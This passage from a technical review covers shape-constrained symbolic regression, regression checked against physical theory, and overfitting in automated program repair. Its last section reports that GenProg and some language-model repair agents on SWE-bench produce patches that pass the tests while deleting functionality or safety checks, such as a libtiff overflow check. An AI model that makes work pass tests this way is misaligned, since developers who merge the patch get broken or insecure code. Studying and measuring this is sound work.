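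Haider and colleagues repeated the comparison with more noise. They also tested the methods outside the training data, by training on the middle of each range and testing on its edges. The table gives the number of problems on which the best method with rules did better than, as well as, or worse than the best method without them.

| Noise | Inside the range (13 problems) | Outside the range (16 problems) |
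|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 better, 6 equal, 5 worse | 0 better, 4 equal, 12 worse |
| 10% | 12 better, 1 worse | 7 better, 9 worse |
| 30% | 9 better, 4 worse | 5 better, 1 equal, 10 worse |
| 100% | 10 better, 3 worse | 10 better, 6 worse |

Inside the range, the rules seem to help once there is noise. That makes sense, because a search can fit false patterns in the noise, and the rules exclude some of them. But the table favors the rules, since it compares the best of five methods that used them with the best of only three that didn't. Haider and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the best methods of the two groups.

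Haider and colleagues found no convincing evidence that shape constraints help more outside the range than inside it, and concluded that the effect depends heavily on the problem. This is surprising because better extrapolation was the main purpose of the constraints, and the friction plots in the first study did look better with them.

The effect of the rules differed sharply between two of their problems. The Pagie formula, 1/(1 + x⁻⁴) + 1/(1 + y⁻⁴), rises in every direction away from zero. With 30% noise, plain genetic programming's error on it outside the range of the data fell from 377% to 9% when the rules were added. On the Kotanchek formula, the rules raised that error from 28% to 266%, even without noise. Three of the constrained searches had the same median error on Kotanchek, 266.22%, which would be expected if all three had fallen back on a constant. A polynomial fitted under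 the same rules had an error of only 6.6%, so the cause is more likely to be the search or the interval check than the rules themselves.

### Polynomials under the same rules

That polynomial came from shape-constrained polynomial regression, which fixes the form of the model in advance and adjusts only its coefficients. It enforces a rule by requiring the slope to be a sum of squares, which can't be negative. One such sum is 3(x − 1/3)² + 2/3, which proves in one line what interval arithmetic needed four pieces to prove. The method finds the best coefficients by solving a convex optimisation problem, so a single run is enough.

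In the first study, this method had significantly lower test errors than any of the evolutionary searches under the same rules. Its error for static friction was 1.77%, against 7.76% for the best of the others. But its formulas could be much longer. The polynomials went up to degree eight, and a polynomial of that degree with five inputs has 1,287 terms, while genetic programming could use at most 50 symbols. The polynomial is therefore a poor replacement for symbolic regression when the goal is a formula that people can read.

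The ranking changed in the follow-up. Haider and colleagues tuned the evolutionary searches more carefully and chose the polynomial's settings to suit noisy data, and the polynomial then did worse than most of its rivals. The results evidently depend as much on tuning as on the methods. In *SCRBenchmark*, Bachinger, Werth and colleagues (2025) point out that the field had no established benchmark and propose one that measures error, broken rules, extrapolation and the effect of noise.

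The rules did at least keep polynomials from the worst extrapolations. On the noise-free Pagie problem, an ordinary polynomial had an error of 462 million % outside the data range, and adding the rules reduced it to 64%.

### Discarding, separating or scoring violators

When the check found that a formula broke a rule, genetic programming in the first study gave the formula the worst possible score, so it almost never became a parent. Kronberger and colleagues' other algorithm, built on ITEA, keeps two populations. It selects for low error among formulas that satisfy every rule, and for small violations among the rest. A mutated formula from either population can end up in either one, so a formula that breaks a rule can have descendants that satisfy them all. The final answer always comes from the population of formulas that satisfy every rule.

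Haider and colleagues' third option minimises each violation alongside the error. A violation's size is how far the computed interval extends beyond the permitted one. For x³ − x² + x, the computed slope interval is [−1, 4] and the permitted slopes start at 0, so the formula receives a violation of 1 although it breaks no rule. Interval arithmetic overestimates the range as much as before, but the overestimate now worsens the formula's score instead of removing the formula from the search.

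With several quantities to minimise, an algorithm such as NSGA-II looks for formulas that no other formula dominates. One formula dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Dominance becomes rare when there are many objectives, and NSGA-III is a variant for such cases. Haider (2022), in *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III*, compared the two algorithms on nine problems, with test points outside the training range. One of the problems, a gravity-like formula with nine inputs, had ten rules, which makes eleven objectives. NSGA-III had the lower median error on all nine problems, by 0.03 to 5.7 percentage points, though the differences were not statistically significant. It was also faster on all nine, by amounts ranging from under 1% to 43%.

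### When a penalty does not bind

A simpler soft constraint adds the violation to the error, multiplied by a weight λ. Suppose formula A has an error of 0.010 and a violation of 0.5, while formula B has an error of 0.030 and obeys the rule. Their scores are

A: 0.010 + 0.5λ  B: 0.030

A wins whenever λ is below 0.04, because 0.5λ is then less than 0.020. In that case the search is working as designed when it selects A, even though A violates the required shape.

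A weight of 0.05 would fix this pair but not every pair. The weight needed is the violating formula's advantage in error divided by the size of its violation, so for the same advantage in error, a smaller violation requires a larger weight. For example, a formula with the same error as A and a violation of only 0.05 would beat B at any weight below 0.4. The user has to choose the weight before knowing which formulas the search will find.

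Squaring the violation, a common choice because it suits gradient-based fitting, reduces the penalty on small violations even further. Suppose the best-fitting slope is s = −0.1, the rule requires s ≥ 0, and the error is (s + 0.1)². Adding a penalty of λs² for negative slopes moves the best slope to −0.1/(1 + λ), which is −0.05 at λ = 1, −0.001 at λ = 99, and negative for every finite λ. With a penalty proportional to the violation itself, λ|s|, the best slope in this example reaches zero at λ = 0.2.

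The problem arises only where the data and the rule conflict. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) includes a test of this case, in which the true curve slopes slightly downwards in the middle although the rule forbids any decrease. The test enforces the rule at 200 points and checks it separately at 10,000.

Treating the violation as a separate objective avoids choosing a weight but postpones the decision. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both remain at the end of the search, and the user gets A if they then pick the formula with the lowest error. Haider, Bachinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Constraint Evaluation Methods for Shape-Constrained Regression*, compromise by increasing the weight step by step during the search. Early on, the search can explore formulas that break the rules, but later the penalty is too large for them to be kept.

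### Do soft constraints keep useful formulas alive?

The argument for leniency is that a search that discards violators also loses the better formulas that later generations could have made from them.

Haider and colleagues' error tables give this argument some support. Inside the data range, they compare NSGA-II with the search that discarded violators on 13 problems at four noise levels. NSGA-II had the lower median error in 40 of the 52 comparisons, the higher in 6 and an equal one in 6. The largest gap came on a formula containing a squared sine, where the errors without noise were 7.4% and 71.8%. Although NSGA-II was more lenient, very few of its final formulas broke a rule (at most 1.6%). The journal version, *Shape-constrained multi-objective genetic programming for symbolic regression* (2023), likewise describes the formulas from the soft approach as "mostly valid".

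However, MOEA/D scored violations in the same lenient way and showed no clear benefit. Without noise, it had a lower error than the discarding search on five problems and a higher error on five. NSGA-II's advantage disappeared outside the data range, where without noise it did better on six problems and worse on six. NSGA-II also differs from the discarding search in ways other than how it treats violators, so some of its success probably comes from the rest of its design. Haider and colleagues found no significant difference between the lenient algorithms and the best of the others.

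Leniency may matter more when the program fits a formula's constants. *Shape Constraints in Symbolic Regression Using Penalized Least Squares* (Martinek, Reuter and colleagues, 2024) observes that most earlier methods choose the constants that best fit the data and only then check the rules. A formula with the right structure can then fail the check because its constants are slightly off. The paper's program first fits the constants without the rules. If the formula fits well, the program continues for up to ten more steps with a squared penalty for violations, at a fixed weight of 1.

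They tested this by running the search to see whether it could rediscover three known formulas within ten minutes, including the bell curve and the force of an electromagnet on an iron ball. Rules helped most when data were scarce. Penalising violations during fitting did significantly better in some tests than using the rules only for selection, and never did significantly worse. However, the program checked each rule at as few as five points, and a squared penalty with a fixed weight may not stop a formula from breaking a rule. The experiment measured how often the search recovered the true formula, so it is weaker evidence about whether the other formulas it produces obey the rules.

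### Building the rule in, or ruling out whole families

Methods that fix the type of model in advance can avoid producing models that break the rules. *ParamBoost* (2026) builds a curve by adding small polynomial pieces one after another, restricting each addition so that the total keeps the required slope or curvature. *A conic optimization framework for shape-constrained functional regression analysis* (2026) turns the rules into conditions on a model's coefficients, for problems in which the inputs or outputs are whole curves. *On leveraging constrained smooth additive regression models for global optimization* (2025) fits smooth piecewise polynomials using necessary and sufficient conditions for a polynomial to stay non-negative on an interval. Such a test doesn't reject valid models, as interval arithmetic can, or miss violations between the points checked, as sampling can. Unlike symbolic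 regression, none of these methods searches for the form of the equation.

A search over forms can also apply bounds to many programs at once. Mell, Zdancewic and Bastani (2024), in *Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation*, put the interval on a program's unfinished parts, whereas the shape check puts it on the inputs. In one example, a program labels video frames of two mice as "sniffing" when the distance between them is at most θ. One of the two training frames has a distance of 101 and no sniffing, and the other has a distance of 65 and sniffing.

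The search starts with the range of θ from 0 to 100 and splits it in half. Any θ below 50 gets the first frame right and the second wrong, so its accuracy is exactly 1/2. For θ between 50 and 100, the accuracy is between 1/2 and 1, so the search splits that half again. Any θ from 75 to 100 gets both frames right. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so the search stops without having examined any θ below 75 individually.

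In ten minutes on real mouse videos, this method found a program for detecting sniffing and proved that no other program within the size limit scored higher. The program scored 0.53 on the F₁ scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and false detections. A search without the bounds reached 0.50 in the same time and could not rule out a score of 1. The bounds helped much less on a second benchmark of 17 tasks. Both searches completed the proof within ten minutes on the same three tasks, and the search without bounds had the better program on two others.

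Here too, straightforward interval arithmetic can give bounds that are too wide, such as 0 to 2 for an F₁ score, which never exceeds 1. Mell and colleagues rearranged the expression so that a repeated quantity appeared only once, the same remedy that worked for the slope of x³ − x² + x.

Their proof of optimality covers only the score on the given examples, so the best program could still break a rule that the score leaves out. But the same kind of bound could apply to a shape rule. Consider the family x³ + cx on [0, 1], whose slope is 3x² + c. If c lies between −5 and −4, the slope lies between −5 and −1, so every member decreases and the search can drop them all after one calculation. If c lies between 1 and 2, every member increases and none needs a further check. If c lies between −1 and 1, the bounds on the slope are −1 and 4, so the search must split the range of c, the range of x,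 or both before it can decide.

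## Formulas that must agree with known physical theory

Shape rules such as "never decreasing" often come from a physical theory, and the theory usually implies more than a shape. Gas adsorption, in which gas molecules stick to a solid surface, is a good example because chemists have both simple rules for it and a complete derivation of one formula. They measure the amount of gas q that a surface holds at a fixed temperature and various pressures p, then look for a formula q = f(p).

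### Three rules for gas adsorption

Fox, Tran and colleagues, in *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System*, took three rules from thermodynamics:

- The surface holds nothing at zero pressure, so f(0) = 0.
- The amount held never falls as the pressure rises, so f′(p) ≥ 0 for all p > 0.
- The slope at zero pressure is finite. It depends only on how a single molecule interacts with the surface.

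In 1918 the chemist Irving Langmuir published measurements of methane on mica at 90 kelvin. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *AI Descartes*, reprint ten of them. Two quite different formulas come within 2% of the four at the lowest pressures:

| Pressure p | Measured q | 18.8·√p | p/(0.012p + 0.0558) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 30.6 | 30.9 | 30.6 |
| 3.7 | 36.3 | 36.2 | 36.9 |
| 5.2 | 43.7 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
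| 8.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 | 52.7 |

The square-root formula satisfies the first two rules but breaks the third. The slope of a·√p is a/(2√p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Here, the slope is 94 at p = 0.01 and 940 at p = 0.0001.

The last column uses Langmuir's formula, q = q_max·K·p/(1 + Kp), where q_max is the most gas the surface can hold and K measures how strongly the gas sticks. Its slope, q_max·K/(1 + Kp)², is positive everywhere and equals 17.9 at zero pressure in this example, so the formula obeys all three rules. At p = 0.01 it predicts about a tenth as much gas as the square-root formula does.

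Measurements at higher pressures are evidence against the square-root formula, which predicts 208 at p = 122, where Langmuir measured 104. But they would not rule out every formula that breaks the finite-slope rule. The Sips formula, which chemists also use, behaves like a power of p near zero and levels off at high pressure. Cornelio and colleagues point out that it breaks the rule too.

### Checking the rules during the search

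Fox and colleagues gave the rules to two search programs, PySR and the Bayesian Machine Scientist. PySR uses genetic programming. The Bayesian Machine Scientist makes small random changes to a formula and accepts or rejects each one based on how probable the new formula is. That probability combines the formula's fit to the data with its prior, the probability assigned to it before looking at the data.

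A computer algebra system, which manipulates formulas symbolically, computed the limits and slopes of each candidate. To test whether a candidate never decreases, it found the points where the slope is zero and compared the formula's values at consecutive points. For a smooth formula, this avoids the false alarms of interval arithmetic. A check that ran out of time counted as a violation.

Fox and colleagues used penalties because rejecting rule-breaking formulas outright had severely hampered both searches. In PySR, each broken rule multiplied the formula's error by a fixed factor. In the Bayesian search, breaking the rule about zero pressure or the one about finite slope lowered the formula's prior probability, but breaking the "never decreasing" rule did not.

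The data were historical measurements of nitrogen and methane on mica, isobutane in silicalite (a porous form of silica), and nitrogen on an iron catalyst. The table gives the percentage of generated formulas that obeyed each rule, first without the penalties and then with them.

| Data | PySR: zero at zero pressure | PySR: finite slope | PySR: never decreasing | Bayesian: zero at zero pressure | Bayesian: finite slope | Bayesian: never decreasing |
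|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen, mica | 2.2 → 10 | 33 → 41 | 46 → 59 | 37 → 72 | 67 → 73 | 0.46 → 19 |
| Methane, mica | 4.1 → 5.7 | 48 → 54 | 61 → 62 | 33 → 59 | 51 → 59 | 0.51 → 2.5 |
| Isobutane | 3.4 → 5.5 | 65 → 56 | 68 → 58 | 24 → 36 | 46 → 36 | 0.45 → 1.3 |
| Nitrogen, catalyst | 6.2 → 4.7 | 35 → 30 | 79 → 81 | 16 → 85 | 92 → 92 | 0.09 → 2.4 |

At least 90% of PySR's formulas still predicted a non-zero amount of gas at zero pressure. One likely reason is that the penalty multiplies the error, so a formula with a very small error is penalized very little for breaking a rule. For methane, PySR found a formula slightly longer and more accurate than Langmuir's, with an extra constant in the numerator that makes it wrong at zero pressure. The penalty was too small to outweigh the formula's better fit.

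On the nitrogen–mica data, the rules did help PySR, which found Langmuir's formula only with the penalties. The Bayesian search found it with or without them. For isobutane, the accepted formula is a sum of two Langmuir terms, one for each kind of site where a molecule can settle. With the rules, the Bayesian search found that sum, but its poorly fitted constants left an error about ten times too high. PySR selected the shorter (c₁p + c₂)/(c₃ + p), which fits well, but at zero pressure it gives c₂/c₃ instead of zero.

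The checks made the searches about ten times slower, even though the programs stored the results for formulas they had already tested. Fox and colleagues suggest that users for whom this is too slow should search without the rules and then check the finished formulas against them.

### A correct formula that breaks a rule

For nitrogen on the catalyst, the accepted formula is the BET formula, which Brunauer, Emmett and Teller derived for gas that builds up in many layers. With x = p/p₀, where p₀ is the pressure at which the gas turns to liquid, it reads

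q = v·c·x / ((1 − x)(1 + (c − 1)x))

Here v and c are positive constants. The formula rises between x = 0 and x = 1, but it goes to infinity at x = 1 and is negative just beyond, so it breaks the rule "never decreasing for all p > 0". The rule's postcondition is right, but its precondition is too wide, because the formula is only meant for pressures below p₀. As a hard constraint, the rule would have excluded the correct formula. Narrowing the range to 0 < p < p₀ would allow it.

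Neither program found the BET formula. Both also missed it with the rules switched off, and the Bayesian search never used the faulty "never decreasing" rule, so that rule cannot be the whole explanation. Many other formulas fitted these data as well or better, and the measurements stop short of p₀, where the BET formula would stand out. Fox and colleagues advise users to examine carefully which rules they impose and over what range.

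### Testing formulas against a whole theory

The three adsorption rules leave many formulas standing. For example, 1 − e⁻ᵖ obeys them all but has nothing to do with Langmuir's account of how adsorption works. That account begins with a surface that has S₀ sites, of which S are free and Sₐ are occupied. Molecules settle at a rate k_ads·p·S and leave at a rate k_des·Sₐ. At equilibrium the two rates are equal, and the amount of gas held is q = Sₐ. If K stands for k_ads/k_des, then Kp(S₀ − q) = q, which gives

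q = S₀·K·p/(1 + Kp)

A rule check tests whether a formula has a certain property, whereas AI-Descartes, Cornelio and colleagues' system, tests whether a theory's axioms imply the formula. It works in four steps.

1. A symbolic regression program finds several formulas that fit the data.
2. The system replaces the fitted numbers with unknown constants, so that p/(0.00927p + 0.0759) becomes p/(c₁p + c₂).
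3. A theorem prover tries to show that the formula follows from the axioms for some positive values of the constants.
4. If no formula passes, the system measures how far each one lies from the formula that the axioms imply.

On Langmuir's methane data, the formula (p² + 2p − 1)/(0.00888p² + 0.118p), which has two fitted constants, is within 4.9% of every measurement. The formula p/(0.00927p + 0.0759) is off by 12.6% on one measurement. A search that rewarded only fit would choose the first formula, even though it predicts that the surface holds about −66 units of gas at p = 0.1. The prover derived the second formula from the axioms.

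The prover is slow and often gives no answer. Of 14 candidate formulas for methane and isobutane, it proved two, rejected three and ran out of time on nine. Cornelio and colleagues later proved by hand that two of those nine have the form the theory implies for a surface with two kinds of site.

To measure distance from the theory, they compare a candidate f with the formula f_B that the axioms imply, over a region S of inputs:

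β = max over x in S of |f(x) − f_B(x)| / |f_B(x)|

The system uses the prover to check whether the gap always stays below some bound, such as 1%, and adjusts the bound until it has located β closely enough. This method doesn't require writing down f_B.

One test used Kepler's third law, which gives the orbital period of two bodies from their masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance d between them. For binary stars, the three candidate formulas ranked in opposite orders by fit to the data and by closeness to the theory. The best-fitting formula had a maximum error of 0.15% but differed from the theory by up to 0.50% at the data points. The worst-fitting formula, √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)), had a maximum error of 0.53% but came within 0.08% of the theory. In the units used, the true law has m₁ + m₂ in the denominator.

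For the planets of the solar system, the formula √(0.1319d³) stayed within 0.52% of the theory over the whole measured range, although it ignores both masses. The error stays small because the sun is far heavier than the planets. When Cornelio and colleagues widened the range of each mass tenfold, the error grew, which showed that the formula was missing the masses.

AI-Descartes uses the theory only after the regression program has proposed its formulas, so it can reject a bad candidate but can't supply a good one that the search missed. For Kepler's law, none of the candidates could be derived exactly from the theory. The method also needs a complete set of axioms in a form that a theorem prover can read, and few scientific theories exist in that form.

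### Searching inside the theory

*Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, AI Hilbert, that uses the theory during the search. It looks for laws that are polynomial equations. Langmuir's formula qualifies because it can be rearranged as S₀Kp − (1 + Kp)q = 0. The square-root formula also qualifies, because it can be written as q² − a²p = 0, so restricting the search to polynomials does not by itself rule it out.

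The axioms must be polynomials too. Langmuir's can be written as three expressions that equal zero whenever the theory holds:

h₁ = S₀ − S − Sₐ
h₂ = KpS − Sₐ
h₃ = q − Sₐ

If we multiply each of these by any polynomial and add the results, the sum is also zero whenever the theory holds. Langmuir's law is such a sum:

S₀Kp − (1 + Kp)q = Kp·h₁ + h₂ − (1 + Kp)·h₃

The multipliers Kp, 1 and −(1 + Kp) are a certificate of derivability. Anyone can check it by expanding the right-hand side, where S and Sₐ cancel. If an axiom is an inequality, its multiplier is a sum of squares, which can't be negative.

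AI Hilbert searches for the law and the multipliers together. It minimises

Σ |law(xᵢ)| + λ·d

The first term measures how poorly the law fits the data, and d measures what remains of the law after subtracting the best available combination of axioms. If d is zero, the axioms imply the law. The weight λ makes the theory a soft constraint, but the user can make it hard by requiring d = 0. The law must also contain the quantity of interest, which rules out the useless answer 0 = 0, and must leave out quantities that nobody can measure, such as S.

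The system needs no data when the theory is complete. It used four axioms about slow, smooth flow through a pipe to derive the fluid's velocity at a distance r from the centre, u = Δp(R² − r²)/(4Lμ). Here R and L are the pipe's radius and length, Δp is the pressure difference and μ is the viscosity. Cory-Wright and colleagues also recovered Kepler's third law, Einstein's formula for time dilation, the power of gravitational waves from two orbiting masses, and the Bell inequalities of quantum physics. These laws were all already known, so whoever chose the axioms knew which law should follow. When the axioms were incomplete, each additional axiom reduced the amount of data needed.

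The restriction to polynomials excludes laws with exponentials or sines. The user must limit the degree of the multipliers because the computation grows with that degree. A law may still follow from the axioms through a longer proof even if the system finds no certificate within that limit. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review, presents AI-Descartes and AI Hilbert as examples of the combined reasoning that future automated scientists will need.

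### When the theory is wrong

All of this assumes the theory is true. If it isn't, a binding rule excludes the true formula, however strongly the data support it.

For the isobutane data, requiring a formula to follow from Langmuir's basic axioms means accepting a worse fit, because the axioms assume that all sites are alike and silicalite has two kinds. The only isobutane formula that the prover could derive from them, p/(0.709p + 0.157), is off by 51% at one measurement. A formula of the two-site form, which Cornelio and colleagues also found, is never off by more than 10%.

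When the best formula the search finds within the theory is wrong by far more than the measurement error, either the search is too weak or the theory is false. Deriving a formula from a rival theory and scoring it on the same data helps to tell which.

Cornelio and colleagues compared formulas for time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, with two sets of axioms. They fitted four formulas to data from atomic clocks moving at up to 36 metres per second. One set of axioms held the speed of light constant. The other had light gain speed from the moving clock, as a thrown ball would, which implies no time dilation. Both sets are free of contradictions. All four formulas disagreed with the second set even at the measured speeds. The simplest formula, −0.00563v² in units of 10⁻¹⁵, stayed within 2% of the first set's predictions up to a third of the speed of light. The researchers could therefore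 use the data to choose between the two theories, but only because the correct one had already been written down.

Axioms that contradict each other cause the opposite problem. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so every formula is at distance zero from the theory and the constraint excludes nothing. AI Hilbert handles this by choosing which axioms to use, up to a set maximum, while it searches for the law. False axioms tend to be left out because they worsen the fit to the data. Cory-Wright and colleagues report that this recovered the right law from real, noisy measurements in two tests, one with two contradictory axioms and one, on Kepler's law, with an incorrect formula added to a sound theory. Setting the maximum too high lets the contradiction back in, so they suggest trying several values to see how many of the axioms can be trusted.

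A false axiom is harder to detect when it does not contradict the other axioms. To test this case, Srivastava, Lenchner and colleagues (2025), in *SynPAT*, generated artificial physical theories and replaced one axiom in each with a random one that had consistent units and caused no contradiction. They kept the data from the original theory. In their example from Kepler's law, the true axiom F = m₂d₂w² gives the force F that holds a body of mass m₂ in orbit at frequency w, at a distance d₂ from the centre of mass. One replacement was F + 2d₁m₁w² = d₂m₂w². Together with the axiom m₁d₁ = m₂d₂, it implies F = −m₂d₂w², which no pair of bodies with positive masses can satisfy. The equations still have other solutions, so a check for contradictions does not detect the error.

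The table compares AI Hilbert with two programs that use no axioms, PySR and AI Feynman, on 22 problems. It shows how many each solved at three noise levels, given as fractions of the target variable's average.

| Method | No noise | Noise 0.001 | Noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR, no theory | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| AI Feynman, no theory | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Hilbert, correct axioms | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| AI Hilbert, one wrong axiom | 10 | 7 | 5 |

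With one wrong axiom, AI Hilbert solved four to six fewer problems. It still solved one or two more than PySR, but with only 22 problems, that margin is too small to show that a partly wrong theory is better than none. The comparison also favours AI Hilbert, because PySR and AI Feynman had to express the target variable as a function of the others, while AI Hilbert could give the law as an implicit equation.

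In these tests the task was to find the law despite the bad axiom. Srivastava and colleagues also prepared data for the harder task of finding the axiom that conflicts with the measurements and proposing a better one. They write that no current system can do this.

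## Program repairs that pass the tests and remove the function

The most important rule in automated program repair is that the repaired program must still do everything else it did before. Unlike the rules in the regression cases, this one is usually not written down. The data are a test suite, a set of inputs with the results that developers expect. At least one test fails because of a bug, and the repair tool searches for a change to the code, called a patch, that makes every test pass. Researchers call such a patch plausible. It is correct only if it fixes the bug without breaking anything else, including functions that no test exercises. A plausible patch that isn't correct has overfitted the tests.

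### How GenProg searches

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) describes GenProg, which uses genetic programming to patch C programs. GenProg first runs the tests and records which statements the failing tests execute, since the bug is probably there. It then generates a population of random patches that delete code or copy code from elsewhere in the same program. The copying relies on the assumption that a programmer who got something wrong in one place probably got it right in another.

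GenProg applies each patch, runs the tests and scores the patch by a weighted count of the tests that pass. The search continues until a patch passes every test or time runs out. The score reflects only the functions that the tests cover. It also gives the search little direction, because the unpatched program fails only one test for most of the defects in GenProg's main benchmark.

### GenProg's patches re-examined

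In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined GenProg's patches, along with those of RSRepair, which replaces the genetic search with a random one, and a third system, AE. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of GenProg's reported patches passed the tests.

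The fault lay in how the test scripts checked for success. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, the usual signal of success, and did not check the image it produced. For the programming language PHP, the test script itself ran on the patched copy of PHP, so a patch could pass by crashing the script. When Qi and colleagues ran the tests properly, only 29 of the 196 PHP patches passed.

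They then compared the remaining patches with the developers' fixes and built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali deletes a statement or block, forces an "if" to always take the same branch, or makes a function return early.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE | Kali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 | 105 |
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 | – |
| Patches that pass the tests | 110 | 44 | 27 | – |
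| Passing patches equivalent to a single deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 | – |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 | – |
| Defects with a passing patch | 18 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

"Deletion" here includes inserting a single return or exit statement that skips the code after it. Kali did at least as well as the other three systems while choosing from fewer than 1,700 possible patches per defect.

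Deletion is effective at passing tests because the failing test is often the only one that uses the faulty feature. If a safety check wrongly rejects a valid input, and no test supplies an input that the check should reject, removing the check makes every test pass. This happened in libtiff, where the generated patches removed a faulty integer overflow check and brought back a security hole that allowed remote attackers to run their own code. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary work, such as decompressing files.

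Deleting code is sometimes the right fix, so banning deletions would be the wrong remedy. For two of the three defects that Kali repaired correctly, the developers' own fix was also to delete an "if" statement. Qi and colleagues found Kali's incorrect patches useful too, because they often pointed to the exact line that a developer needed to change.

### A second, independent test suite

Qi and colleagues judged patches by reading them and writing tests to expose the errors. Smith and colleagues measured overfitting on a larger scale, using 998 buggy programs that students had submitted for six assignments in a first programming course. Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's description, and a tool called KLEE generated most of the other to run every branch of the instructor's solution. Smith and colleagues gave the repair tools one suite and judged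 the patches by the other.

They ran GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) 62,240 times each on the 778 programs that failed some of the instructor's tests. GenProg found a patch for 60% of these programs and RSRepair for 57%. For both tools, the median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests. On programs that had already passed most of their tests, both tools were more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them.

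Smith and colleagues varied test coverage by giving the tools a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructor's suite. Patches made with more of the suite passed more held-out tests on average. The trend was statistically clear, but coverage explained only a small part of the variation. The source of the tests mattered more. Patches made with KLEE's tests and evaluated on the instructor's did much worse than patches made with the instructor's tests and evaluated on KLEE's.

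Removing unnecessary edits from GenProg's patches did not reduce overfitting, and neither did combining several of its patches for the same bug and taking a majority vote on each output.

The instructor's solutions to the assignments were only 13 to 24 lines of code, so the percentages may not carry over to large programs. However, a reader can follow a patch completely in programs this small.

### A patch for the median of three numbers

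One assignment asked for a function that returns the median of three integers, n1, n2 and n3. A student's version made three checks in order:

1. If n1 equals n2 or n3, or lies between them, return n1.
2. If n2 equals n3, or lies between n1 and n3, return n2.
3. If n1 < n3 < n2, return n3.

The third check leaves out the case n2 < n3 < n1, so for (8, 2, 6) the function ends without returning a value. The rest of the function is correct, including the equality checks, which Smith and colleagues call incorrect. When two of three numbers are equal, that value is their median.

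GenProg searched using KLEE's six tests. The program failed one of them, (2, 0, 1). One of GenProg's patches removed the part of the first check that covers n2 < n1 < n3 and inserted a new check after the first that returns n3 if n2 < n1. With another random seed, GenProg left the first two checks alone and made the function return n3 whenever neither applied. The table shows what each version returns for the six possible orders of three different numbers. The correct answer is always 6.

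| Input | Student's program | First patch | Second patch | Order appears in KLEE's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 6, 8) | 6 | 6 | 6 | yes |
| (2, 8, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | yes |
| (6, 2, 8) | 6 | **8** | 6 | no |
| (6, 8, 2) | 6 | 6 | 6 | no |
| (8, 2, 6) | **nothing** | 6 | 6 | yes |
| (8, 6, 2) | 6 | **2** | 6 | no |

Both patches pass all six of KLEE's tests. The first fixes one input order and breaks two that used to work, while the second is correct for every input. GenProg gives them the same score, just as the straight line and the cubic both had zero error, so which one the user got depended on the random seed. KLEE's tests run every branch of the instructor's solution but cover only three of the six orders, because the other three tests contain repeated numbers.

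### Language-model patches in 2025 and 2026

Repair tools now mostly use language models, and SWE-bench has been their most popular benchmark. Each task gives the tool a real issue, such as a bug report, and the code of the Python project it concerns. The benchmark then tests the tool's patch with the tests from the developers' fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers checked by hand.

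In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-checked 877 accepted patches from three tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix, so Wang and colleagues first ran all the project's test files. This step alone showed that 7.8% of the patches were wrong.

Wang and colleagues next used a language model to write tests that pass with the tool's patch and fail with the developers' patch, or the reverse. They found such a test for 29.6% of the patches. A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily an error, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51. Half of the 22 resolved the issue but broke an unrelated function. They estimate that 11% of all accepted patches were wrong.

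One of these patches closely resembles the libtiff deletions. In the algebra library SymPy, a check that points have no imaginary coordinates wrongly rejected ordinary points when the user had switched automatic evaluation off. The developers corrected the check. The patch from the tool CodeStory skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. But such removals no longer dominate. Among the 77 patches, the difference came more often from a change the developers had not made (21 cases) than from one the tool had left out (4 cases).

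A larger re-check, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found a higher share of errors. It rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, or 19.8%. A language model wrote tests for lines near the fix that existing tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch them. In one task, the web framework Django had to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original tests used only text passwords, and 25 accepted patches failed when the password was a number.

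The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The method strengthened the tests for a similar share of tasks on the more difficult SWE-bench Pro, so the harder tasks did not have better tests.

The two estimates, 11% and 20%, concern different agents and use different standards of proof. Yu and colleagues counted every patch that failed a new test as wrong, whereas Wang and colleagues left two thirds of their suspicious patches undecided. A generated test can also check for a detail of the developers' fix that the issue never required. Yu and colleagues took steps to loosen such tests, but those steps also relied on language models' judgement.

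*Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study that found overfitting less of a problem than researchers had assumed, and therefore uses passing the tests as its main measure. On either estimate, most accepted patches are now right, whereas only 5 of GenProg's 110 passing patches were. But an error rate of 10% to 20% is still large compared with the gaps between leading agents, and a user who merges a wrong patch has a broken function even if most patches are right. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) reports that overfitting patches remain frequent and can pass tests written by developers.

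### Making preserved behaviour count during the search

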